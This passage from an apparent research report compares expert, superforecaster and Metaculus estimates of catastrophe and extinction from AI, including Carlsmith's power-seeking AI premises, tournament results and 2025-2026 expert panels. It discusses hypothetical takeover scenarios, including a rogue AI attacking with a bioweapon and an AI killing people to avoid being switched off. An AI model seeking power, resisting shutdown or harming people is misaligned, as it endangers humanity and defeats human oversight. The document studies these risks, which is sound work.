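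Carlsmith's estimate is broader than the Oxford survey's in another respect, because the systems need not be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. They only have to beat the best humans at some important tasks. Carlsmith also adds up the damage from all such systems, even unrelated ones, much as the Oxford question added up all deaths from AI. His deadline is 30 years earlier than the survey's, and he says that a later one would raise his estimates.

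Carlsmith calls the product a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because somebody might, for example, build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on short-range questions. The reviewers first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and could revise their forecasts in a final round in May 2023.

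Carlsmith (2023) gives the superforecasters' medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. They were more worried than he was about the early premises, giving 80% to such systems becoming possible, 90% to strong incentives to build them, and 58% to their being difficult to make safe. They were much less worried about the later premises, giving 25% to a trillion dollars of damage, 5% to disempowerment following from it, and 40% to disempowerment being an existential catastrophe. Asked directly for the chance that all six premises are true, they gave a median of 1%.

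Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives about 10% for the trillion-dollar failure, 0.5% for disempowerment and 0.2% for existential catastrophe. These products are a rough guide, but they suggest that the superforecasters were close to Carlsmith on the trillion-dollar failure and thought the two later outcomes far less likely than he did.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. The written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, where their record is less proven. He also considered the last premise largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill gives no special authority.

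### How wide is the gap between a trillion dollars and everyone?

Nate Soares, who later gave the Harvard talk, thought Carlsmith's estimate was too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gives quick estimates of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% for the six premises. The table compares the resulting products.

| Outcome by 2070 | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Soares |
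| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over a trillion dollars of damage | 10.4% | 13.5% | 73% |
| Nearly all of humanity disempowered | 0.5% | 5.4% | 69% |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.2% | 5.1% | 69% |
| Over a trillion dollars of damage, without disempowerment | 9.9% | 8.1% | 4% |

The bottom row runs in the opposite order to the rows above it. Soares gives by far the highest chance of existential catastrophe and the lowest chance of a disaster that stops short of it. The superforecasters give existential catastrophe a very low chance, but they give a contained trillion-dollar failure a slightly higher chance than Carlsmith does.

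Soares thinks few AI systems will be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage and still too weak to kill everyone. Small improvements in an AI's thinking may bring large jumps in what it can do, so developers could pass through that range in a weekend. This is close to the all-or-nothing argument Yudkowsky made in Oxford. Soares also doubts that a warning would help. He calls COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments would not even stop risky research on viruses.

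Carlsmith replied with a hypothetical case in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before humans regain control by turning off the internet and destroying many computers. He expected a worldwide backlash, perhaps with countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds, but thought it too specific an outcome to be likely.

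Fifty million deaths would exceed the first Oxford threshold but fall far short of the second. This is one of the few concrete descriptions of an intermediate AI catastrophe in the debate. Neither man had data on how wide the range is. Carlsmith partly conceded the point, saying he had considered tying disempowerment more closely to trillion-dollar damage. If he had raised the probability of that step from 40% to 60%, his estimate for disempowerment would have risen to 8.1% and that for a contained failure would have fallen to 5.4%.

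### Does multiplication make the answer too low?

Soares also objected to the method, because people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If they assign about 50% to each step, six steps give 1.6% and three steps give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it depended more on the number of steps than on the facts about AI.

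The correct probabilities for later steps may well be extreme, because each step assumes that all the earlier ones have happened. In a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, safety has probably proved difficult and governments have probably responded badly. Both make further disaster more likely, and it is hard to imagine them vividly enough when estimating a probability. Soares noticed himself doing something similar. His six estimates multiply to 69%, but he got 77% when he used a version with three premises.

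Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and tried that shorter version himself. He gave a 65% chance that the systems become possible, 35% that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones, and 20% that a catastrophe follows. Multiplied together, these again come to about 5%. He admits that the match is weak reassurance, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

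His better reply is that some claims do require many things to happen. The chance that somebody will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them is tiny, and estimating it with a single question would not make it larger. People can leave real steps out of a short argument, as well as add needless ones to a long one. Carlsmith thought his premises described real and partly separate uncertainties, such as when powerful AI will arrive and how hard it will be to make safe.

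The superforecasters' answers provide a partial test of Soares's objection. Their direct estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their medians, as the objection would predict. But multiplying medians can produce such a gap by itself, as with the Oxford figures. Comparing each person's product with their own direct estimate would be a much better test.

### The later change to more than 10%

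In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report saying that his overall estimate was now above 10%. He explained why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). His original numbers implied about a 92% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe if the systems he described became possible by 2070. When he imagined facing machines that could outdo humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than those odds would justify.

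He also accepted that the change was awkward. Someone with coherent probabilities should never think it more than 50% likely that their estimate of a risk will later double, because the average of their possible future estimates has to equal their present one. Carlsmith wasn't sure he had received enough new evidence to justify the increase, and concluded that he may have been wrong in 2021.

Carlsmith warned in the original report that his estimate might change. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were involved because it worried them, a selection problem much like the one at the Oxford conference.

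The 2022 note revises only the total, to above 10%. If Carlsmith still thought a trillion-dollar failure had a 40% chance of leading to disempowerment, and disempowerment a 95% chance of being an existential catastrophe, the chance of such a failure would have to be more than 26%, about twice his original figure. If he instead kept that chance at 13.5%, roughly three quarters of such failures would have to end in existential catastrophe, leaving less than a 3.5% chance of a trillion-dollar failure that did not.

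## Forecasting tournaments that asked about a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, the year after Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith had measured his middle step in dollars, but the tournament's participants forecast deaths, and one of the thresholds, a tenth of humanity, was close to the Oxford survey's one billion. They had months to discuss their answers and could win prizes for good work, while the Oxford participants had filled in a form during a conference.

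Hadshar counts 169 forecasters, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The last two numbers are probably swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. The experts came from several fields, and about 30 specialised in AI.

The tournament had four stages. Forecasters first worked alone, giving probabilities and writing down their reasons. Later they worked in teams, comparing arguments and revising their forecasts. Each team wrote down the best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones, and the organisers gave prizes for good written reasoning.

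Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, in four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. At Harvard, by contrast, an hour with Soares moved a third of the audience to a higher answer.

The format may be partly to blame. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. Another commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

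### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

A tournament normally rewards the most accurate forecasters, but organisers cannot score a question about 2100 until that year, and nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described the problem of slow feedback three months before the tournament began. It was a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, which had hosted the Oxford conference.

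For dates after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will forecast. An invented forecaster, Ines, shows how it works:

1. Ines gives her own probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, say 1%.
2. She also predicts what the superforecasters and the experts will answer, say 3% and 10%.
3. After forecasting closes, the organisers compare her two predictions with the real answers. The medians for this question were 2.13% and 12%, so Ines did fairly well.
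4. The closer her predictions, the higher her score. Forecasters who combined accurate predictions with persuasive arguments could earn a bonus.

Ines's own 1% doesn't affect her score, so she loses nothing by holding an unusual view and gains nothing directly from being right. The method relies on the hope that people who understand a subject well can also predict what other careful people will conclude. Hadshar cites evidence that high scorers tend to be better at short-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether that extends to forecasts decades ahead.

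A high score may also just reflect knowing the other participants. The superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

### A tenth of humanity and the last 5,000 people

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

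A billion deaths would have been about 15% of humanity in 2008. The tournament's threshold was a little lower, since a tenth of the roughly 8 billion people alive in 2022 is 800 million. The difference hardly matters, because under the power law that Hanson cites for wars, events that kill at least 800 million people are only about 10% more common than those that kill at least a billion. If the population reaches 10 billion, a tenth will be a billion.

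The five-year limit makes the tournament's threshold harder to reach. Twenty million deaths a year for 50 years would have met the Oxford survey's threshold of one billion but not the tournament's.

The tournament's extinction threshold is slightly easier to reach than literal extinction. If the human population did fall to 4,000 about 75,000 years ago, that would have counted as extinction under the tournament's rule.

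The tournament also asked about AI of any kind, while the Oxford survey asked only about superintelligent AI. Some teams discussed narrower systems used in weapons, power grids and food supply. Deaths in a nuclear war started by faulty software could therefore count as deaths from AI in the tournament.

### The step from catastrophe to extinction

The table shows the tournament's median forecasts for AI by 2100 alongside the Oxford figures. "Top scorers" are the 20% of each group with the best reciprocal scores.

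| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction, given catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Top scorers among superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% | 4.8% |
| Top scorers among AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% | 8% |
| Oxford participants, 2008 (a billion deaths, then everyone) | 5% | 5% | 100% |

The Oxford median for a billion deaths lies between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians for a catastrophe, but the Oxford median for extinction is higher than either group's. The main disagreement is therefore about whether anyone would survive such a disaster.

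The last column divides one median by another, which can mislead. The tournament's organisers have released the individual answers, so a reader could calculate each forecaster's conditional probability and take the median of those instead.

The same division for other causes shows how much of the change is specific to AI. The pandemic figures in the next table come from a separate survey run after the tournament. The organisers kept the pandemic questions out of the main discussions because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

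| Cause | A billion deaths (2008) | Extinction (2008) | Second given first | A tenth dead (superforecasters) | Extinction (superforecasters) | Second given first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 5% | 5% | 100% | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 10% | 1% | 10% | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1% | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.18% |

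The superforecasters' conditional figure is about five and a half times lower than the Oxford one for AI, nuclear war and natural pandemics, and 16 times lower for engineered pandemics. The fall from 100% to 18% for AI therefore looks more like a general belief that some people would survive almost any disaster than a new view of AI. Superforecasters still thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to lead to extinction, which matches the ratio implied by the Oxford medians.

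The two groups also agreed closely on how AI compares with nuclear war. Both estimated that nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause the smaller disaster, and that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Such a close match is probably luck, given how heavily people round their answers, but it suggests that the superforecasters disagreed with the Oxford participants more about the size of the risks than about their order.

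The superforecasters' ratio between AI risk and nuclear risk differs from the philosopher Toby Ord's, although Hadshar writes that their ratios between risks agree with his. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century and a 0.1% chance from nuclear war, a hundredfold difference.

Although the superforecasters assigned low probabilities to AI catastrophes, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among different risks. The organisers also asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on these risks. In their final answers, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second.

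### Why some people might survive

According to Hadshar's summary of the teams' arguments, many forecasters thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, which helps to explain the gap between their estimates for catastrophe and extinction. To bring a population of 8 billion below 5,000, a disaster would have to kill 99.99994% of it.

One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes. An AI that wanted to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt these people down, because they could not switch it off. Another team compared them to raccoons, which an AI would not bother to exterminate either.

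Yudkowsky had argued in Oxford that nobody could hide from a hostile AI. The forecasters argued, in effect, that such an AI would have no reason to search for people in hiding. If they are right, even an AI that could easily kill everyone might stop after killing the people who could threaten it.

The argument is much weaker if people die as a side effect of something else the AI does. One team imagined an AI that lowered the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from rusting, and another imagined one that cooled the planet because computers run better in the cold. Either AI could kill the people in the Sahara without knowing they existed, and living far from a city would not protect them.

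Some forecasters expected people to fight back. An AI would need chips, mines and robot factories before it could do without humans, and one team thought the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other countries would try to destroy these while there was still time. This is a reason to expect a contained disaster if the AI is visible and fairly slow. Forecasters with higher estimates thought an AI might improve itself too quickly for anyone to respond, or invent weapons nobody has thought of.

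The 5,000 threshold also slightly weakens one of the optimistic arguments. A team wrote that a single isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon. That may be true, but if the only survivors were a tribe of a few hundred people, the outcome would still count as extinction under the tournament's rules.

The tournament did not ask about existential catastrophes that could leave survivors in remote places with no influence over the future. The Forecasting Research Institute included such catastrophes in a later project, which brought together people concerned about AI and people who were sceptical. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 were roughly 20 percentage points apart, and neither group moved much towards the other.

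In this project, existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The organisers also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within five years. The median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe was only about 20%, so even they seem to have thought that humanity might recover from a disaster that killed most people.

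The sceptics were much less optimistic about the longer run. They gave a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause a major fall in population, very low reported well-being or extinction, and the concerned group gave 40%.

### Did earlier estimates anchor the answers?

Participants could read earlier estimates of AI risk before making their own. A commenter on the results listed seven of them: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, 0 to 10%, 0.05% and 5%. The commenter suspected that the repeated 5% had shifted the experts' answers towards it. This effect, called anchoring, can happen even when people know the first number is unreliable.

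The Oxford survey was probably the source of one of those four 5% estimates. The second to sixth numbers on the list match five entries in Aird's database, in the same order:

- Ord's 1 in 10
- the Oxford survey's 5%
- the 5% from AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers
- Pamlin and Armstrong's 0 to 10%
- a 0.05% estimate by James Fodor, a critic of Ord

Aird's list has three more estimates between the last two. All three come from interviews or online discussions, and whoever compiled the reading might well have left them out. 5% is such a common answer that the match is not proof.

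If the Oxford figure was on the list, the experts' 3% for extinction is not independent support for it, because they may have started from 5% and adjusted downwards. The superforecasters' 0.38% is more informative, because they read the same list and still gave a figure 13 times lower than the Oxford 5%. Anchoring on 5% should have raised their answers, so they might have gone even lower without the list.

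Anchors can also keep estimates down. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, thought others were reluctant to exceed Ord's 10% because they saw it as the most pessimistic respectable answer. Another estimated that about an eighth of the group had used Carlsmith's premises with their own numbers.

The experts shared social ties as well as reading. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This resembles the selection problem at Oxford. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so general pessimism may explain part of the difference between forecasters.

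Wording may also have affected the forecasts. In an experiment in the organisers' survey of the public, a "1 in X" format made estimates of extinction nearly a million times lower. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting personally under the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on forecasters, who are more used to probabilities. A critic replied that even a thousandfold drop among superforecasters would completely change the results.

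The tournament's lead researcher, Ezra Karger, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. Karger adds that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the outcomes of 38 questions were known by mid-2025. Four of these questions were about AI performance on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened, using figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

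| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. Multiplying the four ratios together, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, therefore overstates the evidence.

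Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress, and the experts were further off. Individual forecasters in both groups clearly beat the public but did not beat two simple methods, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk. Their track records therefore give little reason to prefer the experts' extinction estimate of 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse.

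The AI results do weaken one of the reasons for the superforecasters' low figure. In a survey after the tournament, they and the experts estimated the risk again on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace all human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those above because not everyone answered this survey.)

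A person who held both of the superforecasters' views could give such AI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070, since 22.5% of 1% is already 0.225%. That chance looks low after the surprises of the three years that followed. If the superforecasters corrected only their views on timing, their estimate would rise to about 1%, still far below the Oxford survey's 5%. The rest of the disagreement is about what such an AI would do, which mathematics test results can't settle.

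### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, has asked about similar thresholds. Hadshar lists its then-current forecasts for 2100 as 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than 10% of humanity and 1.9% for one that kills more than 95%. The second figure is 48% of the first.

The site also asks for this conditional probability directly, which avoids dividing one group figure by another. As of early 2025, the combined forecast in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) was 45%, from 241 people. The range beside it ran from 13% to 86%, so the forecasters disagreed widely. Even if 95% of people died today, about 400 million would survive, which is far from extinction.

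*Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), a newer question on Metaculus, uses the tournament's threshold. By October 2025, 76 people had answered it, and their combined forecast was 2%. That is about five times the superforecasters' median and slightly lower than the AI experts'.

These answers do not fit together well. If AI has a 1.9% chance of killing 95% of humanity and a 2% chance of leaving fewer than 5,000 people, a disaster that does the first should almost always do the second. But on another question, 44 forecasters estimated that if the population fell below 400 million from any cause, there would be only a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years. Different people answered at different times, which may explain much of the conflict. The conflict also shows how easily two nearly equal group forecasts can make it look as if nobody would survive,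 as the Oxford medians did.

Metaculus also has a question about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills more than a million people before 2050. The 34 forecasters put the chance of an insufficient policy response to such a disaster at 80%. They would probably agree more with Soares, who doubted that governments would learn much from a warning, than with Carlsmith, who expected a worldwide backlash.

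## Expert panels of 2025 and 2026 that asked about smaller disasters

The lowest threshold in the 2022 tournament, the death of a tenth of humanity, is about 800 times the Oxford survey's lowest threshold of one million deaths. Three studies published in 2025 and 2026 asked about much smaller disasters than the tournament did. None of them asked simply how likely AI is to kill a million people, although at least one news report implies that one did.

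### A catastrophe that need not kill anyone

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, ranging from discrimination and fraud to cyberattacks. The research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran the study jointly. It used the Delphi method, which Rowe and Beard had suggested for such estimates. The experts first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

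For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. This format prevents the logical mistake that a severity ladder allows, because the top level can't receive more points than the top two levels combined.

The definition of catastrophic harm covered ten kinds of harm, and any one of them was enough. They included:

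- more than a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence
- financial losses of $100 billion or more
- the collapse of infrastructure across a continent
- the collapse of democracy worldwide, or authoritarian rule that nobody can remove
- a total surveillance state, or a global loss of privacy

Under "business as usual", in which companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. A second scenario assumed practical, cost-effective measures. The table shows the averages for six of the risks. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varies by risk.

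| Risk | Experts | Catastrophic harm, business as usual | With practical measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

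Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that, within five years, AI had a 20% chance of acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons or of doing mass harm that "could kill millions". The word "could" makes this hard to call false, but many readers will have understood it as a 20% forecast of millions of deaths, which the study does not contain.

The chance that at least one of several things happens is at least as high as the chance of any one of them, and it can be far higher. One expert might give 20 points to catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks because hackers could cause $100 billion of losses, while thinking a million deaths almost impossible. Another might give the same 20 points because a terrorist group could release an engineered virus. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore only an upper limit on the average probability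 of a million deaths from that cause, and the true average could be close to zero.

Saeri and colleagues do not separate deaths from other kinds of harm, and their public data cannot be used to do so because each expert gave only one set of points per risk. MIT FutureTech says in a note to its online chart of the results that experts were to use the highest severity level whenever several kinds of harm were possible. A disaster that cost $100 billion and killed 30 people therefore counted as catastrophic, although its death toll alone would have put it two levels lower.

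The financial threshold is also low compared with the death threshold. Hurricane Katrina would have counted as a catastrophe by cost alone. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion and raised it after a pilot test, partly because some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year.

The experts' comments suggest that some of them gave financial losses a lot of weight. One wrote that financial scams using AI already exceed the catastrophic threshold, which this expert took to be $20 billion a year for five years. Another complained that the study's definition would count it as a catastrophe if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, even in a future that was going well for nearly everyone. A third judged disinformation mainly by its effect on democracy. Other experts considered deaths, including one who blamed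 differences of opinion for millions of deaths a year. Saeri and colleagues published only a selection of the comments, so readers can't tell how many experts reasoned in each way.

They also warn against combining the 18 risks, because they did not ask how likely it was that at least one would end in catastrophe. The possible range is very wide. That probability should be at least 21.5%, the figure for the most likely single risk. If 18 independent risks had a 10% chance each, it would be 85%. But the risks are far from independent, and some overlap by definition, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in either of the top two rows of the table.

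The experts may also have been unusually worried. Of the 826 invitees the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey, and other participants nominated themselves. Each expert rated the risks in their own specialism, which Saeri and colleagues suspect may be the ones that concerned them most. The published figures are averages, so a few very high answers can raise them, and the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic harm.

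Even so, the study covers much that the 2008 wording left out. It includes AI of any kind, even AI that people use as a weapon, and disasters that destroy institutions but leave most people alive. Several Oxford participants had themselves named a totalitarian world government as a risk, but the form gave them no way to connect it with AI. The drawback of the wider definition is that its top level groups together a very expensive crime wave, a million deaths and extinction.

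### Fifty deaths and a tenth of humanity

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included questions about AI disasters at two very different levels of severity.

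The lower level was an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

The superforecasters gave a higher estimate than the experts here, though in the 2022 tournament they had given much lower ones for both catastrophe and extinction from AI. Similarly, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had given fairly high estimates for a trillion-dollar failure but very low ones for what might follow. So a forecaster who gives a low estimate of extinction doesn't necessarily think AI is safe.

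Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer expected it to come from transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The Oxford form had no row for such infrastructure errors, and an event that killed 50 people would in any case have been far below its lowest threshold.

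The upper level was close to the one in the 2022 tournament, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave separate forecasts for scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives two more figures from the same wave that do not assume either scenario.

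| Median expert, AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario | 0.3% | 2% | Not given |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts gave a 62% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 50 people by 2050, and a 2% chance that one would kill a tenth of humanity by then. Any disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would also kill at least 50 people, so these estimates imply that, if the smaller disaster happens, the chance of the larger one is about 3%. As with the Oxford medians, this is only a rough guide to what individual experts believed.

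The ratio would be smaller if progress were rapid. The institute's summary gives no separate harm-event forecast for that scenario, but the chance is presumably between 62% and 100%. Dividing that by the 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 gives a ratio between about 12 and 20.

Most of what this report calls intermediate catastrophes would fall between the panel's two levels. Nobody asked the experts about a million deaths, but Hanson's power law allows a crude estimate. If the experts' two answers follow a power law, the exponent is about 0.21, between the 0.10 that fits the Oxford medians for AI and the 0.41 that Hanson cites for wars. The chance that AI kills a million people by 2050 would then be about 8%.

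The 8% estimate is probably too high, because the 62% includes events that cost $100 billion and kill hardly anyone. If such events made up half of the 62%, the same calculation would give about 6%. Deaths from AI may also not follow a power law. The 8% therefore does not confirm the Oxford median of 10%, which also covered fifty more years and only superintelligent AI.

The lower level is more useful as a check on the MIT figures, because both surveys used a financial threshold of $100 billion. The panel's experts gave a 25% chance of a harm event by 2031, apparently assuming that one happens by 2050. If so, their overall chance for 2031 is about 16%. The MIT experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone by September 2030, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Even if 25% is already the panel's overall chance, the two figures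 are surprisingly close.

This may be partly because the panel asked about an event, while at least some of the MIT experts added up losses over five years. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At that rate, losses would reach about $100 billion in five years without any single attack that most people would call a catastrophe, though AI would be responsible for only some of them. The two groups also had different members, and the MIT experts could count damage to democracy or privacy.

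Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent, within a factor of ten, with estimates from forecasting platforms. The Metaculus question they cite also has an either-or threshold, a thousand deaths or $200 billion of losses, so it cannot show whether their experts were right about deaths.

The panel's forecasters disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the upper level. Some expected smaller incidents to frighten governments into taking protective measures first, as Carlsmith had argued against Soares. Forecasters of all kinds agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt.

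In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing weekly forecasts by a group of AI models on a dashboard. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which introduces the dashboard, says one advantage of models is that they can answer questions about many severity thresholds and dates without fatigue. That would make it easy to produce forecasts for a full range of death tolls, including the missing threshold of a million. However, the models search the web before they answer and can read the human forecasts, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is accurate.

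### What AI adds to the risk of an epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) was an earlier study by a group that included several of the same institute's researchers. The group asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under each of thirteen assumptions about new abilities in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study includes the following medians.

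| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a test about laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures to stop people from tricking a model into giving dangerous help, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these would remove nearly all the extra risk.

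Each estimate covers a single year, so it looks small beside figures for a whole century. If the risk stayed at 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic from 2028 to 2100 would be about 20%, and at 1.5% it would be about 67%. The experts did not forecast either of these longer-term chances, and the yearly risk could change greatly by 2100.

The Oxford median for an engineered pandemic that kills at least a million people was 30%, or about 0.39% a year if spread evenly from 2008 to 2100. That is higher than the 2025 baseline, even though the Oxford question concerned an epidemic ten times larger. The categories differ a little, because in its later work the institute counts the accidental release of any pathogen, engineered or not, as "human-caused".

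Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but when the researchers ran the test with the nonprofit SecureBio, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Some of the experts may have assumed that any AI able to pass would also be very powerful in other ways. For them, the news that an ordinary 2025 model had passed would be partly evidence that the test was a poor measure of danger, so the experts' estimate for 2028 should not necessarily now be 1.5%.

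A laboratory experiment gave some support to that second reading. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025, in some cases with the biological safeguards removed. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

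Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the outcome. Their median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

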